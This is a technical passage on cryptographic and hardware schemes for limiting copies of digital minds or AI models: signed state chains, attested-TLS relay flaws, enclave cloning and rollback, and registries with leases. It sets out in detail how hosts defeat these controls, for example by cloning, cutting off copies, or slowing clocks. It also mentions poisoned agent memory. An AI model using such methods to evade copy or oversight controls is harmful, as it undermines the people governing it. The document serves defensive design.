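A list of permitted hashes fails when learning changes the data that was hashed. *Who Governs the Machine* notes that some current AI agents keep memories across sessions. Their weights stay the same, though, so a loader can still check the weights against a fixed hash. An emulated brain that stored memories in its synapse strengths would have no such fixed part, and neither would an AI system that kept training on its own experience.

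For such minds, a chain of signed states would have to cover the whole file and not only the memories. No published scheme for digital minds seems to use one, but it is the same construction that C-FLAT uses for paths, with changes to the file in place of blocks of code:

S(0) = H(F)

S(k+1) = H(S(k), update)

Here S(0) is the fingerprint of the original licensed file, and the update is a hash of everything that changed during one session. The chain would work as follows:

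1. A licensing authority signs S(0).
2. At the end of each session, the attested software saves the new file, computes S(k+1), and requests an attestation report that covers S(k), S(k+1) and the hash of the new file.
3. Before the next session, the loader checks that approved software on genuine hardware produced this report and that the file on the disk has the right hash.

With the toy function, suppose S(0) is 30 and the first three updates are 17, 52 and 09. The states are then 10, 82 and 61. Replacing the second update with 53 changes the last state to 64, and leaving it out changes the last state to 39. With a real hash function, nobody could find a different history that led to the same final state.

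This takes little computation or storage. If one gigabyte of a one-terabyte file changes in a day, a hash tree lets the software compute at most about 1.2 million short hashes over five gigabytes of data, instead of rehashing the full terabyte. AMD's attestation reports are about 1.2 kilobytes each, so a ten-year chain of daily reports would take up about four megabytes. A verifier could check only the latest report and rely on each earlier loader to have checked the one before. Keeping the whole chain would be safer, because if researchers later found a flaw in one firmware version, the verifier could see which sessions had used it.

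A valid chain proves that the current file came from F through these updates, in this order, and that approved software signed each step. It doesn't prove that nobody branched the chain, because two sessions can start from the same state. For example, from state 82, an update of 09 leads to 61 and an update of 44 leads to 96, and both chains are valid.

The chain also does not show that the changes came from learning. If an attacker hijacks the program during a session, the hardware will sign whatever update the program produces. An attacker may not need to hijack the program, since *Who Governs the Machine* warns that an agent's stored memory can carry hostile instructions from one session to the next. An update could also replace every weight with those of another mind, G, and the result would still count as a descendant of F. The loader could reject updates above a certain size, but many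 small ones could have the same effect. A registry could at least count every descendant against F's limit, however much it had changed.

The registry's work would be easier if the report named the original file and the latest state separately. *Confidential Serverless Computing* (2025) uses a similar method for short programs that run in the cloud. Its reports separately identify the shared base environment, the customer's function and the input. A formal analysis with an automated prover showed that, under the stated assumptions, a user who accepts a result can rely on all three.

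### Tying the evidence to a connection

The trust company also has to be sure that the machine it attested is the one at the other end of its connection. TLS, the protocol that secures web connections, opens with a handshake. In version 1.3, the two sides first exchange public values from which both compute the same secret. The server then sends its certificate, signs the exchange so far and sends a closing message. Only then can the two sides compute the application key, which encrypts the actual data. Intel's *Integrating Remote Attestation with Transport Layer Security* (2018) proposed building attestation into the handshake to make attestation easier to use, and several later products did something similar.

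Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet (2026) found a flaw in this approach in *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)*. The server sends its evidence before the application key, which protects the data, exists, so the evidence cannot contain anything derived from that key. They used ProVerif, a program that searches for attacks on protocols, to analyse seven ways of tying the evidence to the connection with combinations of nonces, the server's public key and an early handshake value. None tied the evidence to the application key. A host who put an ordinary computer in the Oslo server's place could therefore relay the trust company's nonce to a genuine protected machine and present that machine's evidence as the ordinary computer's. The trust company would send the key for F to the ordinary computer, the registry would record one instance on certified hardware, and the host would have a readable copy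 of F.

If the evidence contains only the nonce, the host needs nothing more. If it also names the server's public key, the ordinary computer has to sign the handshake with the matching private key, so the host must steal that key first. VulDB's *CVE-2026-33697 in cocos*, an entry in a database of security flaws, describes this requirement for one affected product, Cocos AI. *TEE Anchor* (2026) concludes that designs which include the server's certificate fail only if a private key leaks. The host must also steal a private key if the trust company encrypts F's key directly with a public key named in the attestation report, instead of relying on the connection's encryption.

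The likelihood of such a leak is disputed. In *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026) describe several ways it could happen. Software might load the private key from outside or have a bug that reveals it. The random numbers used to generate the key might be predictable, and some AMD Zen 5 processors could return poor random values while signalling success. Two virtual machines resumed from the same saved state might also generate the same key, which is a particular worry when the aim is to prevent copies.

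The flaw has a severity score of 7.5 out of 10, the same as Heartbleed, the 2014 bug that exposed the memory of many web servers. Sardar and his co-authors list 14 published entries against this kind of attestation, but there are fewer separate findings. Three entries describe the same flaw in Cocos AI, and the highest-scoring one concerns policies that fail to detect substituted software images, which appears to be a different fault. Still, the list shows that vendors accept the problem. Privasys moved two of its products to a different method in September 2026, and the people who wrote one of the affected IETF drafts withdrew it in July. As of September, Sardar and his co-authors still considered systems from Edgeless Systems and Meta vulnerable. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* identifies Meta's system as Private Processing, which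 handles AI requests for WhatsApp.

They recommend attesting after the handshake, when the application key exists. The protected software puts a value derived from that key into its report, and the trust company compares it with the value from its own side of the connection. If the host's ordinary computer sits between the trust company and the genuine machine, it has a separate connection to each, with different keys, so the two values don't match. A stolen signing key doesn't help, because it can't make the two connections share an application key. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) describes a different method, in which the client holds back everything after its first message until it has verified that the server's contribution to the shared secret came from protected memory.

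Van Lare (2026), in *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, correctly stresses that the researchers broke a protocol, not the hardware. He is an executive at Anjuna, which sells an alternative that attests the machine first, gives it a secret only if it passes, and then builds the connection from that secret. The trust company's release of F's key would follow the same order. However, someone still has to deliver the first secret, and if the trust company encrypts it with a public key from the attestation report, a leak of the private key defeats this method too.

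Sardar, Moustafa and Aura (2026) showed in *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* that in Intel's design and one IETF draft, attestation evidence replaces the server's usual certificate. The client learns which software the server runs but not which server it is, so an attacker can divert the connection to another machine with the same software without stealing a key. *PRA-TLS* (2026) describes a similar relay attack for TPMs, carried out by a compromised program.

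For many cloud customers, having a connection diverted to a genuine machine running the right software would do little harm. *TEE Anchor* considers this a threat only if the attacker can physically tamper with the destination, and proposes that organisations vouch for their own machines. Under a cap, a host might divert the connection to a server in its own basement, where it could open the case and attach a device to the memory bus. The registry would therefore need to check the chip identifier in each report against a list of certified chips. Participants in the IETF's discussions have asked how a verifier would obtain the legitimate identifiers.

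## Cloning and rollback of protected programs

A TEE lets the host start and stop the program inside it. The host can therefore start the same software a second time and obtain another, equally accurate attestation report, so a report cannot rule out a branch in a chain of signed states. Using this control to give one program two separate histories is called a forking attack.

### One chip, one sealing key

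SGX identifies an enclave by its measurement and its author's key. All enclaves that a host starts from the same code share both, and Intel acknowledges that nothing distinguishes such enclaves on one machine. The chip sets no limit on their number beyond the available memory and processing power.

Sealing makes the problem worse. An enclave loses its protected memory when it stops, so it saves what it needs to a disk that the host controls. It seals this data by encrypting it under a key that the processor derives from a secret in the chip and one of the enclave's two identities, so two enclaves with the same code on the same chip get the same key. Suppose the Oslo server uses SGX, and the trust company checks the loader and sends it the key for F. The loader seals that key so that it can restart after a power cut. The host then starts a second loader from the same code. This loader gets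 the sealing key from the processor and decrypts the saved file to obtain the key for F without contacting the trust company, so two instances are running while the company has a record of only one.

Briongos and Soriente (2023) distinguish live from non-live cloning in *No Forking Way*. Live cloning copies a running program together with the contents of its memory, so a cloned mind would continue from the moment of copying. SGX prevents this because the processor tracks which enclave owns each page of protected memory and won't let another enclave use a copy of that page. Non-live cloning copies only the code and the saved state, so the new instance starts from the last save. SGX prevents this across machines because each machine derives a different sealing key and cannot open a file sealed on another. It does not prevent non-live cloning on a single machine, where protected memory limits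 the number of instances. A large server may have a terabyte of protected memory, enough for one instance of a one-terabyte mind or about a thousand instances of a one-gigabyte mind.

### Two ways to fork a program

A protected program can be written as a rule f that takes the current state and an input and produces the next state. (The capital F still stands for the mind file.) If the program starts in state S0 and receives inputs I1 and I2, an honest host gets:

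S1 = f(S0, I1)

S2 = f(S1, I2)

The protected program seals each new state to disk. *The Forking Way* (Wilde, Gruel and colleagues, 2024) compares the two ways a dishonest host can fork the program, cloning and rollback.

| | Fork by rollback | Fork by cloning |
|---|---|---|
| Start | One instance in S0 | Two instances, both in S0 |
| Input I1 | S1 = f(S0, I1) | One instance moves to S1 = f(S0, I1) |
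| The host's trick | Restarts the program with the old file, S0 | Sends I2 to the other instance |
| Input I2 | S2′ = f(S0, I2) | The other instance moves to S1′ = f(S0, I2) |
| Instances running at once | One | Two |

Suppose S0 is an account holding 100, I1 pays 80 to Anna, and I2 pays 80 to Ben. On an honest host, the program pays Anna and then refuses to pay Ben because only 20 is left. After either kind of fork, the program pays both.

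Brandenburger, Cachin and colleagues (2017), in *Rollback and Forking Detection for Trusted Execution Environments using Lightweight Collective Memory*, treat forking as a more general attack than rollback, because several instances can answer different people at the same time. A host limited to one instance can fork the program only by rolling it back at least once. An instance cap has to prevent cloning above all, since rollback doesn't change the number of running instances. Rollback could still defeat a cap indirectly if the software records on its own disk that it has used up its permission to start another copy, because the host could restore the permission by replacing that file with an older version.

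### What a counter catches

The standard defence against rollback is a monotonic counter, a number in hardware that can only go up. Before saving, the program raises the counter, say from 41 to 42, and includes 42 in the encrypted file. When it restarts, it compares the number in the file with the counter. If the host supplies the previous file, the program finds 41 instead of 42 and refuses to continue. The host cannot alter the number in the file, because only the program can obtain the file's key.

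*CHIMERA* (Liu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) explains how a power cut during a save can cause problems. If the machine fails after the counter reaches 42 but before the program has saved the new file, only file 41 exists, and the program will never accept it. If the program saves first and then raises the counter, a crash between the two steps lets the host go back to the older file. For a digital mind, raising the counter first risks losing the mind altogether unless someone has the authority to restore a backup, while saving first lets the host rewind it by one save.

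Counters are also slow. Liu and colleagues cite about 97 milliseconds to raise a TPM's counter and 35 to read it. *CVM-STORE* (Sommer, Misono and colleagues, 2026) cites 60 to 250 milliseconds for SGX's counters, which wear out within days under heavy use. The delay would matter little to a mind that saved its state once an hour. Finding a counter is a harder problem. *The Real Menace of Cloning Attacks on SGX Applications* (Briongos, Karame and colleagues, 2026) reports that SGX programs in the cloud no longer have access to hardware counters, and Sommer and colleagues write that confidential virtual machines have no equivalent. A counter also belongs to one machine, so a program that relies on it cannot simply move to another.

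Even a perfect counter would not stop cloning. Suppose two instances of a mind both load file 41 while the counter stands at 41. Both pass the check, and neither changes the counter until it next saves. If the software saves once a night, both instances run all day. That night, one raises the counter to 42 and the other raises it to 43, so only file 43 will open the next morning. A stricter program would detect that the counter had jumped by two and stop. But the host could switch off the extra instance before it saved and start another the next day. The counter would then rise by one each night, as expected, while two instances ran every day.

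### Seventy-two SGX programs

Briongos and her co-authors examined how often real designs have this weakness. They took projects from two public lists of SGX research and software, leaving out those without documentation. They also left out libraries and frameworks, because a host can clone only a complete program. For the remaining 72 projects, they read the published description and any available source code to work out whether an attacker could gain something by rolling back or cloning the program. They did not count attacks that only made the program unavailable.

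About one in five of the programs studied, 14 in total, were vulnerable to cloning. Eleven of these had no protection against forking. The other three used monotonic counters, which protected them from rollback but not from cloning. Seven of the 14 never saved any state, so they could not be rolled back, but they could still be cloned.

Databases did worst, with nine of 14 vulnerable. A host who runs two copies of a database can send one customer's updates to one copy and another customer's queries to the other, so the second customer never sees the changes. Privacy services were vulnerable because they hide each user's request among everyone else's. A host who divides the users among several clones leaves each request hidden among fewer others.

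An attack on BI-SGX, a system for computing on private data, shows how a monotonic counter can fail when a host runs two instances of the same enclave. The BI-SGX enclave encrypts each item of data and stores it in an outside database under a number. In the original version, a dishonest host could return any item it liked when a researcher requested a particular number. Other researchers proposed that the enclave take the number from a monotonic counter and seal it together with the data. Briongos and Soriente implemented this repair and then defeated it with two instances of the enclave. If the counter is at 7, one instance raises it to 8, and the host pauses that instance while the other raises the counter to 9. Both then read the counter, get 9, and seal different data as item 9. Both items pass every check, so the host can choose which one the researcher's calculation will use. BI-SGX's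 developers agreed to take cloning into account in later versions.

Many of the 72 programs in the sample are research prototypes, and 42 had no complete public code, so much of the analysis rests on descriptions. The one-in-five figure may also understate how often cloning would defeat a cap on copies. The researchers counted a program as vulnerable only if cloning broke something it was supposed to guarantee, and they marked cloning as not applicable to any of the seven machine-learning systems. Presumably a second copy of a model does no harm when the aim is to keep the data or the model secret, but under a cap the second copy would itself be the violation.

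### Clones on blockchains

A protected program could guard against forking by checking its state against a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain together, agreeing on one order for all transactions. Wilde and colleagues examined 29 designs that combine blockchains with TEEs and found that a host could still fork five of them. Four were vulnerable to cloning alone and one to both cloning and rollback. Three of the five (Ten, Phala and the Secret Network) were already in use or close to it.

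On Phala, each program runs on a single machine. The machine's operator could start a second instance and cut it off from the ledger, so that it kept an old state. Customers' queries don't pass through the ledger, and both instances have the same code and address, so the operator could choose which one answered. On the Secret Network, an operator could redirect a query to another instance of the same program with different data.

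The attack on Ten is the most relevant to votes and stipends. Each of Ten's enclaves draws a random number, and the one with the lowest number gets to propose the next batch of transactions. Nothing stopped an operator from starting more enclaves to draw more numbers. If ten operators run one enclave each, each has a 10% chance of winning. If one of them starts nine clones, that operator holds 10 of the 19 draws and wins about 53% of the time. A system that gave one vote to each attested instance of a digital mind would have the same flaw. Wilde and colleagues told all three projects about the attacks in July 2024, and Ten acknowledged the problem.

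A program that saves no state is still vulnerable to cloning if its results depend on chance. In the FastKitten design, a host could run two copies of a lottery, look at both results and publish the one it preferred. Someone negotiating with a digital mind could similarly hold the same conversation with twenty clones and keep only the most favourable outcome.

### Detecting a sibling on the same chip

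A program can try to block clones by occupying something that exists only once on each machine. *Proof of Luck* (Milutinovic, Wu and colleagues, 2017) describes a blockchain in which enclaves draw random numbers to choose who adds the next block, much as on Ten, so it has to stop operators from drawing many times. According to Briongos and colleagues, the enclave takes every monotonic counter on the machine when it starts, which leaves none for a clone. Wilde and colleagues instead say that clones can start, but each one raises the counters, and at the end all but one find an unexpected value. On either account, the method depends on counters that cloud machines no longer offer. Taking all of them also prevents any other program on the machine from using one.

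CloneBuster, which Briongos and Soriente built with two colleagues, needs no special hardware. The cores of an Intel processor share a cache, a small, fast memory for recently used data. On the test machine, the cache was divided into sets of 16 slots. An enclave with CloneBuster fills 12 slots in each of several sets with its own data, then repeatedly reads the data back and times each read. A clone runs the same code, so it tries to fill 12 slots in the same sets. There isn't room for 24, so each instance pushes out some of the other's data, and the next reads take longer.

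The operating system might try to steer the two instances to different cache sets, since it controls four of the address bits that determine where data goes in the cache. Those four bits allow 16 possible positions. CloneBuster monitors all 16, so the clones always collide. If the operating system deliberately disturbs the cache, it only causes a false alarm.

CloneBuster achieved an F1 score of 0.999 on an otherwise idle machine and 0.994 while a video encoder was running. The F1 score combines the share of clones caught with the share of alarms that are correct, and a perfect detector scores 1. The researchers report a slowdown of at most 4% in their introduction, but the average slowdowns they measured were between 4.2% and 4.9%.

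Those scores are for single observation windows of 1,024 reads. On the idle machine, about 0.2% of the windows without a clone raised a false alarm. A window lasts at most about an eighth of a millisecond, so a program that watched continuously would check about 8,000 windows and raise about 16 false alarms every second. This matters little for the intended use, which is to watch during short, sensitive steps, such as between raising a counter and saving a file. Enforcing a cap on copies would require watching for as long as the mind ran, so the software would have to wait for many alarms in a row before acting.

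CloneBuster can also allow a set number of instances. If each set has W slots and the rule permits N instances, every instance fills m slots, where

W/(N + 1) < m ≤ W/N

With 16 slots and a limit of two instances, each instance can fill six slots (m = 6). Two instances fill 12 slots without disturbing each other, but a third brings the total to 18, and all three detect the conflict. The researchers tested limits from two to five. With windows of 256 reads, F1 was around 0.99 on a quiet machine and fell to 0.93 in the worst case on a busy one. Limits of six or seven are impossible with 16 slots because no whole number m satisfies the formula.

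Of the defences against cloning on a single chip, this one comes closest to an instance cap, and it needs no outside party. But it covers only one machine, and it counts copies of a program rather than copies of a mind. If one loader program could run any mind, F and another mind, G, would look like clones of each other. The trust company could avoid this by assigning each mind its own group of cache sets. The design allows 64 groups.

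A more serious limit is that Briongos and Soriente assume the cloud provider tells the truth about which processor it uses. They designed CloneBuster to defend against an attacker who has taken over the operating system, but under a cap on copies, the provider itself might want to run another one. Briongos and Soriente also leave open whether an operating system could hide a clone by interrupting the program only occasionally.

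### A new identity at every start

A program can make itself distinguishable from its clones, without having to detect them, by creating a new key pair each time it starts and never saving the private key. Wilde and colleagues describe Twilight, a payment network that protects its enclaves this way. If a dishonest operator forwards one encrypted payment to two instances, only the instance with the matching private key can open it.

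The loader that fetches the key for F already creates such a key pair. But it loses the benefit by then sealing the key for F, because any clone on the same chip can open the sealed copy. The simplest repair is to approve only loaders that keep the key in protected memory and request it again after every restart. The trust company would then see every start, but it would have to be reachable whenever a server rebooted, or the mind would stay switched off.

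*SinClave* (2023) goes further and changes the measurement itself. The verifier generates a unique token, which the host loads as part of an extra page at the end of the enclave. This gives each enclave its own measurement, which the verifier can calculate in advance. The verifier accepts each token only once, but a host could still load the same token into two enclaves, and they would then have the same measurement and therefore the same sealing key. The verifier would reject the second enclave's report, but that enclave could still open anything the first had sealed. Enclaves that seal under their author's identity, rather than their own measurement, would share keys even if their tokens differed.

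Fresh identities work only if someone keeps a list of them. Wilde and colleagues point out that a blockchain would need a registration process and a way to remove an enclave's old key when the enclave crashes and restarts with a new one.

### Keeping the latest state somewhere else

Since cloud machines lack counters, several systems keep the counter on other computers. ROTE uses a group of enclaves on different machines to protect other enclaves against forking. Nimble, ADAM-CS and similar services also record which state is the latest. Sommer and colleagues put the delay of freshness services at 1 to 76 milliseconds for each new state. Their own system, CVM-Store, confirms updates in batches every 1 to 281 milliseconds. Longer intervals make it faster, but a crash can undo all updates since the last confirmation.

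These services mainly address rollback, and Liu and colleagues set cloning aside as a separate problem. A service can hinder clones if it accepts a new state only when it follows from the latest one. After one instance reports S1 = f(S0, I1), the service would refuse another instance's S1′ = f(S0, I2). But the service can't refuse a clone that never reports its state. To stop such a clone, the software would have to wait for confirmation of each input before the mind acted on it, much as Christiano's trusted device signs every input with a count. A delay of 76 milliseconds would limit a mind to about 13 inputs a second, while a delay of one millisecond would allow a thousand.

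The service can itself be cloned. If a host runs two sets of ROTE's enclaves when the system is first set up, each set can confirm a different history, so ROTE relies on a trusted administrator during setup. Narrator, a similar system, has each of its enclaves write an identifier for its machine to a blockchain. A second enclave on the same machine finds the entry and does not join. This check fails if the blockchain temporarily splits into two versions, as Bitcoin sometimes does, because the host can show each enclave a different version.

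Brandenburger and colleagues instead have the program's users detect forks together. The program numbers its answers and ties each one to the history before it. Once a host has shown two users different histories, it can never merge those histories without one of the users noticing. If Anna and Ben each have an answer numbered 14 from the same mind, and the answers differ, they know that someone has forked it. With this method, a protected database ran at between 72% and 98% of its previous speed. But the method requires users who trust one another and compare answers, so it would not detect a clone that a host kept for private use, because the host would be the clone's only user.

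### Telling copies apart and counting them

Confidential virtual machines have somewhat better identifiers than SGX enclaves. *CoRIM-SEV* (2024), a draft on how to describe AMD's attestation reports in a standard format, identifies each instance by the report's REPORT_ID field. Two virtual machines launched from the same image on the same chip would therefore have different values of REPORT_ID. The draft identifies the instance's group by the chip's identifier, or by the cloud provider's identifier if the provider signs with the alternative key that conceals the chip.

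Intel's TDX also gives each virtual machine a random 256-bit identifier, which appears in *td scope metadata*, a table of the records that Intel's software keeps about each machine. A registry could rely on this identifier only if it is part of the signed quote, which the table does not establish. If it is not, the registry could instead identify each machine by the hash of the loader's fresh public key, which the report already contains.

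Identifiers still don't show how many virtual machines are running. Suppose the trust company sends out new nonces at 9 a.m. and receives three reports with three different identifiers. At least three virtual machines were running at about that time, but there may have been more, because the host decides which machines answer. If the company has collected ten identifiers over a year, the host may have run ten instances side by side or restarted one instance nine times.

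One virtual machine could also contain several instances of the mind under a single identifier, so the verifier has to read the measured software to confirm that it starts F only once.

Asad and colleagues note that SEV-SNP does not guarantee availability, so a host can pause a virtual machine or cut its network connection at any time. If an instance stops answering, the trust company cannot tell whether it has crashed or is still running but cut off from the network.

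## Enforcing a maximum number of copies

The trust company cannot count copies of F by asking servers to answer, because the host decides which of them do. It can count the keys it gives out, though. F sits encrypted on every server's disk, and no machine can run it without the key, so the company can use the key as a gate. It would then act as a registry, the service that records which instances are running and decides whether another may start. With a cap of N = 100, the procedure might be:

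1. A licensing authority gives the registry the fingerprint of F, the limit of 100 and the key.
2. A host starts the approved loader, which sends the registry an attestation report.
3. The registry checks the report and counts the instances of F on its list. If there are fewer than 100, it adds the new one.
4. The registry sends the key, encrypted so that only this loader can open it.
5. When an instance stops, the registry takes it off the list.

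Apart from the count, the first four steps add little to the key release that companies already use to protect commercial AI models. The fifth step is difficult because a stopped machine cannot report that it has stopped, and a host that wants a 101st copy has an incentive to claim falsely that one of the hundred has shut down. The registry also cannot take the key back, because it has no access to the loader's protected memory. The loader therefore has to stop the mind itself when its permission ends, and the registry relies on the measurement to show that the loader contains the code for this.

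The systems closest to this procedure limit copies of cloud programs. Their designers were not considering digital minds, and some of their choices have different implications when the copies are persons.

### A registry for cloud programs

Normally, a program's owner has to attest every new SGX enclave before sending it any keys, so the owner must be online whenever the cloud provider wants to add one. There would be little point in using an enclave if the owner gave the keys to the provider instead. *ReplicaTEE* (Soriente, Karame and colleagues, 2018) describes a service that does the owner's job and also limits the number of copies. The limit is meant to prevent forking. For example, if a password service allows three guesses per account, an intruder who starts 50 copies of it gets 150 guesses.

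ReplicaTEE has a provisioning layer and a storage layer. The provisioning layer is a small group of enclaves that attest new copies and hand out keys. The owner attests this layer once, uploads the program's expected measurement, its secret key and the maximum number of running copies, and can then go offline. The provider receives the program without the key. For each program, the storage layer records the maximum and a list of enclaves, with each one's status and when its lease ends. A lease is permission to run that expires unless the provisioning layer renews it.

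Suppose F is the program, the bound is 100 and 99 copies are running. A host in Lyon wants to start another:

1. The host creates an enclave, loads the program and asks the provisioning layer to admit it.
2. The provisioning layer attests the enclave, agrees a secret channel with it and stores its status as "attested".
3. A routine that runs at intervals takes the next enclave in the queue and counts the copies that are running. There are 99, so the Lyon enclave may start.
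4. The provisioning layer sends the enclave the secret key and the time at which its lease ends.
5. It stores the status as "running", and only then turns to the next request.

If a host in Bergen is next in the queue, the routine counts 100 and leaves Bergen waiting. A crash between steps 4 and 5 does no harm, because another member of the provisioning layer takes over, finds the Lyon enclave still waiting and sends it the same key again.

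To stop the Lyon copy, the host asks the provisioning layer to delete it. The layer marks the copy "to be deleted" but still counts it as running. Soriente, Karame and colleagues point out in *Seamless Provisioning and Decommissioning of Trusted Execution Environment-based Applications in the Cloud* that the service cannot tell whether the provider really stopped an enclave. It therefore waits for the lease to end, when the program inside the enclave must halt by itself. Suspending a copy works the same way, except that the record stays on the list as "suspended" and the host can later ask to resume the copy if a slot is free.

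The routine that removes deleted copies also renews leases, and it runs shortly before the current lease ends. A slot could therefore become free before the old copy had to stop. To enforce a strict cap, the registry should renew leases before the deadline and remove records only after it.

The routine also renews the lease of every copy marked as running, without checking that the copy is alive. A copy that crashes therefore keeps its slot until the host reports the crash. This is safe for enforcing a cap because it overcounts running copies. It also gives an honest host a reason to report crashes promptly, since reporting frees the slot.

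Cloning or rolling back the registry's own enclaves could produce two lists, each with room for 100. ReplicaTEE guards against this with a storage layer that runs on 2f + 1 servers and works correctly even if an attacker controls f of them. With f = 1, there are three servers, A, B and C, and a record counts once two of them confirm it. Suppose the attacker controls B while Lyon and Bergen both request the last slot. B could try to confirm Lyon's claim with A and Bergen's with C, so that each claim had two confirmations. Older protocols needed 3f + 1 servers, or four in this case, to prevent this. ReplicaTEE uses MinBFT, in which a small enclave on each server signs every message together with a number from a counter and never reuses a number. B therefore cannot send A and C different messages under the same number, and a server can detect a missed message from a gap in the numbers. The guarantee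 fails if the attacker controls two of the three servers.

Soriente and colleagues consider their assumption reasonable because storage servers run no customers' code, which makes them harder to break into. That argument addresses intruders, but not a provider that owns all three servers and wants an extra copy, so a cap would need storage servers that belong to independent organisations.

In ReplicaTEE, the owner chooses the maximum number of copies, and the provisioning layer accepts uploads from any customer the provider has authenticated. An AI company could therefore register the same file under two names, with a limit of 100 each, and run 200 copies. A registry for minds would have to accept limits only from the licensing authority and compare the fingerprint of each decrypted file with those already on its list.

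The overhead looks manageable. In Soriente and colleagues' tests with three storage servers, the system admitted up to 85 enclaves a second. Each admission took about 270 milliseconds, nearly all of it for attestation. Renewing a lease took less than a millisecond, and the system handled 9,800 renewals a second with three servers and 4,700 with five. At the lower rate, and with ten-minute leases, one group of five servers could serve about 2.8 million copies. The ninety million digital minds in Shulman and Bostrom's stipend example would need 150,000 renewals a second, or about 32 such groups. The work would be easy to divide among groups because each mind's copies are counted separately. But the test servers shared a local network, and storage servers in different organisations would take longer to agree.

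### Copies that admit one another

Dang and Chang (2019), in *Autonomous Membership Service for Enclave Applications*, replace the separate registry with a system called AMES, in which the running copies of a program maintain the list themselves and jointly control whether another can join. They mention two uses that resemble an instance cap. One is limiting a program to a single running instance. The other is the floating licence, where a company buys, say, 100 licences and any 100 employees can use the software at once. AMES would remove the need for the central licence server that normally does the counting. An instance cap on F has the same form as a floating licence with N seats.

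The owner attests the first copy, gives it the program's secret key and can then go offline. As more copies join, they elect a leader using Raft, an established protocol. The leader regularly sends every other copy a short message, called a heartbeat, and expects a reply. When a new copy asks to join a group of three or more, the leader attests it, checks that adding it would not exceed the limit, and sends the entry "add this copy" to the others. Once a majority of the group has stored the entry, the leader gives the new copy the key and the list of members, and tells the others to update their lists.

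The group works as long as enough copies can reach one another. Dang and Chang call a copy isolated if it is alive but cannot exchange messages in time with half of the group, rounded down. For a group of n copies, the condition for failure, which they call anarchy, is:

crashed + isolated > ⌊(n − 1)/2⌋

The half-brackets mean rounding down. In a group of five, the right-hand side is 2. The group survives two crashes, or one crash and one isolated copy, but one crash and two isolated copies put it in anarchy. A group of 100 can lose 49 copies, while a group of two can't lose any because the right-hand side is 0.

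The program can survive anarchy if the leader is still active and can get enough replies. Otherwise every remaining copy eventually shuts itself down. This protects the count, because no part of a divided group can keep admitting members on its own. But if a mind has only two instances, a crash in one could stop the other even though it is healthy, so AMES is a poor fit for small caps.

Restarting after a complete stop brings back the counting problem. The owner has to attest a new first copy, but can't tell whether the old group has halted or the host has cut it off. An owner who restarted too soon would have two groups, each able to grow to 100 copies. An owner who wanted extra copies could do this deliberately, so a licensing authority would have to hold the key for F and attest the first copy itself.

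Dang and Chang found that five standard benchmark programs took between 5% and 16% longer with AMES than in an ordinary enclave. Shorter heartbeat timeouts increased the overhead. The overhead was also higher for a program that did little except compute, because AMES saves time by attaching its messages to traffic that the program sends anyway. Moving from five copies to nine changed the overhead by less than one percentage point. A digital mind would compute almost continuously, which suggests an overhead near the upper end of this range, but the timeouts in these tests were all under a third of a second. If each copy only had to contact a registry once a minute, the overhead should be far lower.

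AMES guarantees that its members agree on the membership list, but it doesn't guarantee how many copies are running. An expelled copy keeps computing until it has tried and failed to win an election, then halts. In the leader-election tests, the time limit for such an attempt was five times the longest heartbeat timeout, or up to 1.5 seconds. The group may admit a replacement before the expelled copy halts. This overlap is harmless in a database because the members ignore messages from the expelled copy, but that copy still counts toward a cap on minds while it runs.

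A dishonest host might greatly extend that time. AMES runs its own code in one thread of the program and the program's work in another, and the operating system decides which threads get processor time. The host could run the mind's thread while giving little or no processor time to the thread that is supposed to shut it down. A loader for F would therefore need its check inside the mind's main loop, so that the mind cannot compute its next step until the check has passed.

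### What to do about a silent copy

Both designs have to decide when a copy that has stopped answering no longer counts toward the limit. Fernandez, Brito and colleagues (2023), in *A Last-Level Defense for Application Integrity and Confidentiality*, explain why a server without a time limit can't get this right. If it lets a replacement start, the old copy may still be alive but slow, or the host may have paused it or blocked its messages. If it waits for an answer and the old copy has crashed, no replacement will ever start. Their system, which allows one instance of a program at a time, therefore gives each instance a lease of a few seconds.

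Leases enforce the cap only if the registry waits for a copy's lease to expire before giving its slot to another copy. Suppose the cap is 100, all 100 slots are full, and each copy contacts the registry every minute to renew a ten-minute lease. Eight copies renew at minute 0 and then lose contact. If the registry refills their slots after one missed renewal, the eight may still be running on valid leases, so up to 108 copies could run at once. If it waits until minute 10, the old leases will have expired before any replacements start.

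| What happened to the eight | Registry refills after one missed minute | Registry waits out the lease |
|---|---|---|
| They are alive, but the host has cut them off | 108 copies run from minute 1 to minute 10 | Never more than 100 run |
| They crashed | 92 run for one minute, then 100 | 92 run for ten minutes, then 100 |

The registry has no way to determine which row of the table applies. Reassigning the slots early could let eight extra copies run for nine minutes, a total of 72 minutes of unauthorised running time, while waiting could leave eight slots empty for nine minutes longer than necessary, also a total of 72 minutes.

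The two risks are equal only if the cut-off happens once. A dishonest host could cut off the eight replacements as soon as they started, wait another minute and get eight more. Each group runs until its ten-minute lease ends, so after nine rounds there would be 80 copies in eight slots and 172 in total. If hosts did this with every slot, 1,000 copies could be running at once under a cap of 100. In general, under a cap of N, the number of running copies can reach N times the lease length divided by the registry's waiting time. The registry must wait at least as long as the lease to keep the number from exceeding N.

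In practice, it has to wait slightly longer. Fernandez and colleagues allow for clocks that differ from true time by up to ε, so a copy's clock and the registry's can be 2ε apart. They also allow for the period P between two checks of the lease, during which a copy may not yet have noticed that its time is up. The registry can reissue a slot at:

end of lease + 2ε + P

With clocks accurate to 50 milliseconds and a check every second, the extra wait is 1.1 seconds. The software also checks the lease before any operation that could send out results or change stored data, so a copy without a lease cannot act on the outside world even during that last second. The copy can still think, because the software's purpose did not require preventing that.

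Soriente and colleagues describe lease length as a trade-off between security and the overhead of renewals. For minds, interruptions matter as well. With ten-minute leases, a nine-minute network fault stops no copies, but an hour-long fault stops all 100. With day-long leases, an hour-long fault would stop no copies as long as they renewed often, but a crashed copy could block its slot for a day. The registry would also need up to a day to stop a copy whose licence the authority had withdrawn.

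### Clocks that the host cannot slow

Leases work only if each copy can measure time accurately. Suppose a host makes the clock in the Oslo server run at a tenth of its normal speed. The copy there takes 100 minutes to notice that its ten-minute lease is over, while the registry reissues the slot after ten. Each copy slowed this way can therefore share its slot with a second copy for 90 minutes, even though the registry waited for the lease to expire. If the host can stop the clock or keep setting it back, the copy never detects that its lease is over.

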